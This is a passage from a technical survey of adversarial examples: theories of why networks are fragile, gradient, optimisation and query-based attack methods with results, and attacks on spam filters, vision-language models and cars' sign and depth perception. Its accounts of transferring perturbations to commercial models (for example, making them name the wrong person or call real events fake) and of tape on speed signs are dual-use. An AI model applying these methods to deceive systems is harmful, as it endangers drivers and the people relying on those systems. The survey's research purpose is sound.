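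Nakkiran also built a problem that has no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is entirely black (−1) or white (+1) apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its predictions for almost every test image. After only one pass through the data, the network had still been robust. Memorising the wrong labels made it fragile, much as in Tanay and Griffin's noisy toy case.

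Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and say they never claimed that non-robust features explain every attack. They claim that fixing the accidents would still leave networks vulnerable. The two sets of experiments are consistent with this.

### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show why fragile features can be worth learning. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of $d$ weak inputs is $\eta y$ plus random noise with variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

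With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak input predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.06 moves that mean to $-0.03y$, and its sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot reverse the strong input, because that would take a change of more than 1.

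Combining the two sources more cleverly does not help. When the strong input disagrees with the weak ones in ordinary data, the strong input is almost always the one at fault, so an accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones. This happens in about 5% of examples. After the attack, the same disagreement appears in about 95% of examples, and now the strong input is right. The classifier has no way to tell these situations apart. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on ordinary data has a robust accuracy of at most

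$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\delta .$$

A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong input gets 95% on both measures.

This conflict depends on the setup's assumptions, and more training data would not remove it. If the strong input were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak ones and make no errors, with or without an attack. The conflict also requires many weak inputs with independent noise and an attacker who can shift all of them. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they in effect assume no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. People seem to be a counterexample for photographs, although networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features.

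Some of this carries over to real images. On MNIST, a standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, and including more of them raised accuracy but lowered robustness. The conflict between accuracy and robustness may still be avoidable, since Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds a fragile one.

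### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Superposition puts the weakness in how a network stores features. A layer with two dimensions can store two features at right angles, and then activating one does not affect the reading of the other. With three features, some must overlap. If the network spaces them 120 degrees apart, activating one by 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. In general, if feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the reading for feature $j$ is

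$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

This sum is the interference, and it stays small on normal inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that all the overlaps add in the same direction, just as many small pixel changes add up in a linear score.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks whose task was to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer was the same for the altered input as for the original. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and accuracy under attack fell as the number of classes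 per dimension rose.

The attacks also pointed in nearly the direction the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and a gradient attack would roughly follow that gradient with or without superposition.

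Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would change the scores of the eight classes not involved in it (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Superposition in that layer therefore cannot be the only cause, though earlier layers may also have contained some. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

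Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their toy networks, which compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They could not control superposition in a full-size network, so they measured it indirectly in ResNet18 by training sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. Reconstruction errors were smaller for robust networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that untested confounds limit what such indirect measures can show.

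*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a rival explanation for the link between adversarial training and superposition. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. If that is right, the ResNet18 result supports Ilyas and colleagues' account about as well as Gorton and Lewis's.

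### Whether the same changes sway people

If perturbations contain real information about a class, people might respond to it too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that perturbations computed on networks pushed people's answers towards the target class when they saw the images only briefly.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different wrong class. For example, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the copy perturbed towards the class in the question 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.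 A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People's answers also changed with the class they were asked about, so they were not just picking the more distorted copy.

The effect is real but tiny, and it fits the idea that some perturbations follow patterns in natural images. The team computed the perturbations against several networks at once, which probably favoured patterns that the networks share. Perturbations like Nakkiran's might not influence people at all.

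Studies with more obvious alterations are harder to interpret. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict the label a machine would give a picture, even when it looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues, and found that the agreement dropped to near chance under tighter controls.

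Making a network robust does not make it sort pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained networks put in different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to separate it from another network. The average had to be 50%, because anyone who disagrees with one network in a pair must agree with the other. One network could still have matched people better than the rest, but none clearly did. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were not small perturbations of photographs, so the experiment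 tests something broader than what adversarial training aims for.

### Which results separate the explanations

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is consistent with nearly every account of their cause. Networks trained on similar data could share fragile features or arrange their features in similar overlapping ways. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way. The retraining result of Ilyas and colleagues shows that not all adversarial examples are accidents of a single network, but superposition could still be a cause because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, the features that interfere may themselves be useful.

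Crawford and colleagues separate accidents from shared features more directly. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how far each successful perturbation moved the copies' average output. They counted a perturbation as largely specific to the attacked network if this was less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes. On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful perturbations met that test at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and only 0.2% at 8/255. Nakkiran's examples show that such accidents also exist at 8/255, but a standard attack rarely finds them. (Identically built copies could share a quirk that is not in the data, so these shares may be too low.)

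The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights do little harm, cut the network-specific share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L2 change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

Superposition is harder to isolate. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit it to activate features in combinations that natural images never produce. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that also found adversarial examples among natural-looking images, and these examples probably need another explanation. To separate superposition from non-robust features in a full-size network, researchers would have to change how tightly the network packs its features without changing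 which features it learns, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

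## Laboratory attacks on image and text classifiers

In the standard laboratory test of evasion, researchers freeze a trained model, fix a norm and a perturbation budget, and run an attack on every image in a test set. They then report either the share of images the model gets wrong or the share it still gets right, called robust accuracy. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand, which is much harder when there are a thousand classes.

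When an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist within the perturbation limit, and a better attack might find it. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high, but it can't be too low, because each successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists. Stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered the measured accuracy.

### One gradient step, and many

The attack on the four-pixel classifier, which moved each brightness by 0.1 in the direction that raised the loss, was a complete example of the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues defined it for any model with a gradient:

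$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss for the true class $y$. The method computes one gradient and spends the whole budget at once.

Goodfellow and colleagues produced the best-known adversarial example from a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed each input value by 0.007, about one grey level, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. When GoogLeNet was given only the added pattern, it labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so even the network did not classify the pattern itself as a gibbon.

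Because the gradient changes along the way, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes it after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves a point that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted point. With an L-infinity budget, this just means clipping each value separately. Biggio's group had used much the same idea on PDF files four years earlier.

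A small example shows why the extra steps help. Suppose that changing two pixels by $a$ and $b$ gives the score

$$s = 0.1 - a + 0.3b - 10ab,$$

that a positive score means the correct class, and that the budget is 0.1 per pixel. At the original image, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ both reduce the score, so the fast gradient sign method jumps to $a = 0.1$, $b = -0.1$. But there the last term adds 0.1, and the score is 0.07, which is still correct. PGD with steps of 0.04 takes a different route:

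| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.10 (clipped from 0.12) | 0.04 | −0.028 |

After the first step, the slope for the second pixel has changed sign, so the attack starts to brighten that pixel instead of darkening it, and by the third step the classifier's answer is wrong.

Mądry and colleagues' attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point inside the budget, and a tester can repeat it from several such points. The researchers tried 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of test images. The attacks ended at many different places, but the final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became a common benchmark.

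Even early attacks made undefended models fail almost completely. All the results in the table come from a single gradient step. A maxout network is a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Source | Model and images | L-infinity budget | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Shallow softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
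| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1, on rescaled pixel values | 87.15% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.3 | 93.6% |

The networks also assigned high confidence to their wrong answers, averaging 97.6% for the maxout network on MNIST. However, the MNIST attacks were allowed to make large changes to each pixel. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, which would fool any classifier.

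Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, repeated the MNIST test on a small convolutional network at a range of budgets. The error rate depended heavily on the budget.

| L-infinity budget | Error rate after one gradient step | Error rate after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 15.4% | 24.9% |
| 0.15 | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.20 | 72.1% | 94.0% |
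| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The network looks robust at a budget of 0.02 but helpless in the last row. Using PGD instead of a single step makes the most difference in the middle of the range. At 0.15, PGD leaves roughly half as many correct answers as the one-step attack. The PGD figures may still overstate the network's robustness at the larger budgets. Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01, so no pixel could move more than 0.2 from its random starting point, while crossing the whole permitted range at a budget of 0.15 can take 0.3.

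Results also vary widely between networks. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) tested the fast gradient sign method against five small networks. On MNIST, a simple convolutional network lost 84 percentage points of accuracy, while VGG11, a deeper network, lost only 4. On Fashion-MNIST, VGG11 lost 60. Zarras et al. conclude that vulnerability depends heavily on architecture, but the attack takes only one step, so a small loss is weak evidence of robustness. A small loss can also occur because the model was already inaccurate. MobileNetV2 lost 3 points on CIFAR-10, but it had been right only 18% of the time before the attack.

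### Searching for the smallest change

A test with a fixed budget shows only whether an attack succeeds within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer $t$. Gradient descent cannot work on that condition directly, because a label changes abruptly and has no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised

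$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty $f$ is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class leads the target. If "dog" scores 5 and the target "cat" scores 2, then $f$ is 3. Once "cat" is ahead, $f$ stays at 0 and only the size of the change matters, so the search shrinks the change until the image lies just past the boundary between the two classes.

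The constant $c$ sets the weight on reaching the target relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST, the search rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but values above 1 made the changes larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the search repeatedly to find the smallest $c$ that worked.

Using raw scores also matters because the usual training loss is almost flat around an image that the network classifies confidently. The average slope of that loss was about a millionth at the original images and about a half at the nearest adversarial examples. With the training loss, a value of $c$ large enough to start the search would be far too large for the rest of it.

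Finding the smallest change that fools the four-pixel classifier requires no search. The score is 0.3 and the weight vector has length 2, so the boundary is an L2 distance of 0.15 away. Moving each pixel by slightly more than 0.075 crosses it, so the gradient-sign attack's budget of 0.1 was larger than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner tested undefended networks on 1,000 images from each of three collections, with randomly chosen wrong classes as targets. They let the one-step attack change images by any amount. The last column comes from a separate version of their attack that minimises the largest change to any pixel.

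| Images | One gradient step: reached the target | Carlini-Wagner: reached the target | Average L2 change | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 100% | 1.76 | 0.16 (41 grey levels) |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.013 (3 levels) |
| ImageNet (Inception v3 network) | 2% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.006 (1.5 levels) |

These results are also a decade old, but they show that testing with a weak attack can make a model seem much more robust than it is. A researcher who had only the one-step method might have concluded that Inception v3 resists targeted attacks. Much of the improvement over that method came from taking more steps. A repeated version of the gradient-sign attack, close to PGD, produced the target label 99% to 100% of the time, with average changes up to about two thirds larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

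When any wrong label counted as success, the one-step method also succeeded on every ImageNet photograph, with an average change of 0.004, or one grey level, so the panda was a typical case. Carlini and Wagner write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes it by one level, can produce any desired label on ImageNet. This cannot be true for every image and target, because their average change for random targets was one and a half levels.

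Researchers can use the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image to calculate robust accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$, which is the share of images that need a change larger than $\epsilon$. The search can miss the true minimum, so the calculated accuracy may still be too high.

### Attacks without the model's weights

An attacker who makes adversarial examples on a substitute model may not need to query the target, but many of those examples fail to fool it. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a larger network trained to resist attacks, 40.9% of them fooled their original maxout network, compared with 89.4% of examples made on the original network itself.

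Raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack is one way to make an adversarial example more likely to fool another network. The search then continues until the wrong class leads by a margin of $\kappa$. This puts the example deeper inside the wrong region, so a network whose boundary is in a slightly different place is more likely to misclassify it too. A larger $\kappa$ also requires a larger perturbation.

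If the target returns its scores, the attacker can search by trial and error. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to do this. The attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each stripe's colour values by the maximum allowed. Each later query picks a random square and sets each of its colour channels to the top or bottom of the permitted range. The attacker keeps the square if it reduces the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and otherwise discards it. The squares start at about 5% of the image's area, or 50 pixels across in a 224-by-224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

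Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Their query counts include only successful attacks.

| Undefended network | Attacks that failed | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the random stripes alone fooled VGG-16 at least half the time. Stripes and squares are more effective than the random noise described earlier because a convolutional network applies small filters to groups of neighbouring pixels. When all the pixels under a filter change together, their effects can add up, whereas independent changes partly cancel. On ResNet-50, replacing the squares with the same number of scattered, independently changed pixels raised the mean number of queries from 73 to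 401.

The large budget also helped, since it was about 12 times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to cause some error on Inception v3. With an L2 budget of 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of photographs for that network and averaged 1,100 queries when it succeeded.

Access to the gradient does not always help an attack, because some networks have gradients that point in useless directions even though adversarial examples are close by. On one network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist L-infinity attacks on MNIST, PGD with 100 random starts and an L2 budget of 2.5 reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 2.4%. AutoAttack, a widely used set of tests, includes both Square Attack and gradient methods.

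Some services return only the final label, which most small changes leave the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. HopSkipJump, one of several label-only attacks that Andriushchenko and colleagues contrast with their own, avoids this problem by working at the decision boundary. The attacker starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and uses binary search to move it towards the original image until it is only just misclassified. A tiny random change then restores the correct label about half the time. The attacker tries a batch of such changes, adds those that kept the wrong label and subtracts those that did not. The sum points roughly away from the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, moves the image back towards the original and repeats the process.

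The direction is expensive to estimate. Near a flat boundary in $n$ dimensions, a batch of $B$ random changes gives an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true direction is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi n}},$$

as long as $B$ is much smaller than $n$. With 100 queries, this is 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.02 for an ImageNet photograph of 150,528 values. Raising it to 0.2 for the photograph would take about 10,000 queries, and that pays for a single round. Even a poor estimate is useful, so an attacker can spend much less per round and take more rounds.

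In an attack of this kind, every image that the attacker holds between rounds is already misclassified, and further queries only bring it closer to the original. The success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well the attack works. A fair comparison with Square Attack would give the share of images that came within a stated distance of their originals after a stated number of queries.

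### Spam messages

Hummel and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise spam among text messages. It correctly classified 98.75% of 558 unaltered test messages and caught 66 of the 71 spam messages among them. They then altered a few spam messages in three fixed steps: replacing some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", adding spaces, and ending with a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time."

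The letter substitutions did not change the classification of any displayed message from spam to legitimate. DistilBERT missed one spam message in its original form but detected it after the substitutions.

Hummel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data. Their results cannot establish this, because the attacks differed as well as the data. The attack on the digits used the network's gradient at every step, while the researchers chose the text edits in advance and would have made the same ones against any filter. Random noise would be a closer image equivalent of those text edits, and it seldom works either. The polite ending is a weak form of the old "good words" trick, since nobody checked which words this filter associates with legitimate messages. The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately did not search for effective edits.

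Gradients can guide attacks on text as well. HotFlip, a 2018 method, uses the gradient to estimate which swap of a character or word would raise the loss most. In 2020, Jin and colleagues found that models based on BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT was distilled, are vulnerable to carefully designed changes in wording.

Changing one word out of twenty is small by the L0 norm but can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so researchers also have to show that a reader would still understand the message the same way.

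### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in text. It has no fixed list of classes, so researchers have to decide what counts as an error.

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) took pairs of photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and altered the first so that Qwen3-VL, a model with public weights, would describe it as the second. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that the picture contained a cat and denied that it contained a dog.

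Qwen3-VL converts a picture into visual tokens, each a list of numbers describing one patch. The attack uses the gradient to alter the dog picture so that each of its tokens resembles the token in the same position in the cat picture. The L-infinity budget is the most that any pixel value may change, as a fraction of its full range. Across 469 pairs, the attack succeeded on 8.7% with a budget of 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255, 64.4% at 8/255 and 72% at 16/255.

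Many of the failed attacks partly worked. In 80.6% of pairs at 4/255, the model's output confirmed that the target object was present, although it often also reported the original object. Sometimes the output combined the two pictures, for example by describing the cat as lying on the sunlit steps from the dog's photograph.

Videos were easier to attack than photographs. With a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one level, complete replacement succeeded on 35.9% of 128 pairs. The videos and photographs came from different collections, which may explain part of the gap.

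The choice of quantity to optimise again made a large difference. An attack that pushed the model towards the word "cat" in answer to one question levelled off at about 24% on photographs, and an adapted version of an earlier method never succeeded on them at any budget. Poor results from such methods could easily have been mistaken for robustness below 4/255. The percentages depend on a single AI model's grading of all the answers, which was not checked against human judgments. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also did not test whether the changes transfer to other models or survive compression. They say their figures cover only what it takes to replace the content, not what a usable attack would require in addition.

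Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested whether attacks transfer to commercial and other production models without using those models' weights. They ran PGD on several public CLIP models, which are trained to match pictures with captions, and altered each picture within a budget of 8/255 until its encoding resembled that of a target. In one experiment, they altered a photograph of each of ten famous people towards each of the other nine, then asked four models to identify the person in each of the 90 resulting pictures.

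| Model | Failed to name the true person | Named the chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The columns differ because targeted attacks usually succeed less often than untargeted ones. Even so, attackers who computed perturbations on public models could make systems whose designs they did not know return a chosen wrong name a fifth to a half of the time.

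In another experiment, the team altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to match the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of attempts and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. The attack was harder on pictures with prominent writing, probably because the models could read it. For some of these pictures, the team raised the limit on pixel changes to 32/255, which made the changes much easier to see.

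### From error rates to errors in service

These experiments show that classifiers trained in the ordinary way misclassify slightly altered versions of most test images, and that a computer can find those versions quickly. Carlini and Wagner's attacks each took at most a few minutes per image. The weakness exists at the stated budget, whether or not anyone has exploited it outside a laboratory.

The error rates do not predict how often a working system fails, because researchers attack every input in the test. If attackers alter a share $q$ of the inputs to a system in service, its accuracy is

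$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{attacked}}.$$

At a budget of 0.30, the digit network of Hummel and colleagues is right on 98.63% of unaltered inputs and 0.41% of altered ones. If attackers altered half of all inputs, the network would be right 49.5% of the time. If they altered one in 10,000, it would be right 98.62% of the time, and its operator would probably notice nothing. The laboratory test measures both accuracies but cannot measure $q$, the share of inputs that attackers alter, because the researchers set it to 1.

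## Researchers' attacks on physical objects and products in service

In most laboratory tests, researchers feed the altered values directly to the model and count its answer as the result. A product gets its input through a camera or an upload, often compresses it, and runs other software before and after the model. Any of these steps can defeat a perturbation that works in the laboratory, though some help the attacker instead.

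### Compression, detectors and human viewers

JPEG compression saves space mostly by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and faint perturbations consist largely of such detail. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured how much compression weakens four black-box attacks. The attacks used an image classifier's confidence scores to alter pictures of cats until the classifier labelled them as dogs. They included Square Attack and the team's own method, ECLIPSE, which estimates the gradient from queries and then blurs the estimate so that neighbouring pixels change together.

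To test whether the changes were noticeable, the team also trained detectors to tell each attack's pictures from the originals by their frequency patterns, and asked 127 people to rate how altered each picture looked. The detector score in the table is the chance that the detector rates a random altered picture as more likely to be altered than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

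| Attack | Lost less than 0.3 of confidence after JPEG | Survived JPEG | Detector score | People's ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.33% | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 26.67% | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 4.00% | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.67% | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |

In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues report success rates after JPEG compression of 89% for ECLIPSE and 27% for Square Attack. These are the shares of pictures for which the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3, so they don't show whether it still labeled the pictures "dog". ECLIPSE stops searching as soon as that confidence passes 0.5, so a picture that loses 0.25 can end up near 0.25, and the classifier may well label it a cat again. By the team's stricter measure, a loss of less than 0.05, ECLIPSE leads by only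 about five pictures in 150. Most examples from every attack lost at least 0.05.

Blurring accounts for most of ECLIPSE's resistance to compression. Without it, 0.67% of the examples survived JPEG compression. But when the team showed people the blurred and unblurred versions side by side, more than half thought the blurred one looked more altered. The team also lowered the L-infinity budget from 0.1 to 0.05 for the human ratings, so those ratings do not apply to the JPEG-compressed images.

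ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture. The researchers ran the target network themselves, so the experiment does not show whether a commercial service would have noticed that many queries.

### Printed signs and striped surfaces

An attacker who alters a physical object cannot set each pixel. The camera sees the object from a changing distance and angle, in whatever light there is, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. Researchers therefore look for a perturbation that works on average over many simulated views:

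$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x+\delta),\, y)\big],$$

where $T$ is a random combination of changes such as resizing, rotation and lighting. A pattern that works from thirty metres away usually has to be bold, so these attacks tend to limit the area they cover and let the colours inside it change by any amount.

In a 2017 experiment, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a computer vision system classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (Fortune, 2020). A driver would see the stickers but still read "STOP". *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a method of this kind by Eykholt and colleagues, robust physical perturbations (RP2), which chooses the pattern by optimisation and prints it as stickers.

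Early attacks targeted research models. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that printed adversarial speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Its researchers believed this was the first such attack. Few teams have since tested commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used stickers or posters to hide a sign or make a false one appear. Only two tested a commercial car, and each used just one model of car.

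Striped patterns exploit a different weakness, in how machines judge distance. A stereo camera is a pair of cameras set slightly apart. Software finds the same point in both images and works out the distance from how far its position has shifted. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, a point that shifts by $d$ pixels is at a depth of

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

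Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. The back of a van 10 metres ahead then shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If someone has painted it with stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, the software finds equally good matches at 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's group, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such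 as braking. The announcement gives no success rates, so it shows that the effect can happen in a real vehicle but not how reliably.

Stripes alone do not always work. Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that a plain repeated pattern confined to a small patch barely affected the model, which estimated a depth of 7.1 metres when the true depth was 7. They also had to optimise the pattern's structure, and they report that the resulting patch also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise treats repeated blocks as only one of three features that matter, and tests them on a ground vehicle with cameras at the height of a typical SUV's.

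It is debatable whether the striped patterns count as adversarial examples, because the two images really are ambiguous and conventional matching software makes the same mistake as a neural network. Rampazzi points out that the mistake can happen without an attacker, for instance when a vehicle approaches a striped fence. A car's records might look very similar whether it braked for a fence or a planted pattern, which would make such attacks hard to count. Her group's defences change how the software handles repeated patterns, because the group did not think that more training examples would fix the cause.

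### Traffic signs and commercial cars

One of the best-known attacks on a car in service used a strip of tape. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the security company's 18 months of research on cameras from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. The researchers first designed stickers that made their own webcam and classifier misread a 35 mph sign as 45. Similar stickers made a 2016 Tesla display a limit of 85. The researchers then reduced the stickers to one piece of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle of the 3, and the car still displayed 85.

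By then the attack did not need a computer. The tape makes a 3 look a little more like an 8, and someone could have guessed where to put it. The product was also easier to fool than the laboratory model, which had kept reading the signs correctly when the researchers put stickers in random places.

The misread sign made the car speed up only if the car had an early version of Tesla's cruise control, which could adopt the detected limit as its set speed, and the driver double-tapped the lever to engage it. The car then accelerated towards 85 mph, and the test driver braked well before it reached that speed. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, adds that this cruise control also responded to vehicles ahead, so the tape could not have sent the Tesla into stopped traffic. McAfee's researchers could not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera, but they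 tested that camera only briefly.

Wang and colleagues tested more broadly whether published attacks carry over to products. They used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, whose brands were all among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They rebuilt RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, all of which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. Because the cars' own models were secret, they computed the stickers for each attack on two public models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. For each combination, the researchers drove the car towards the altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

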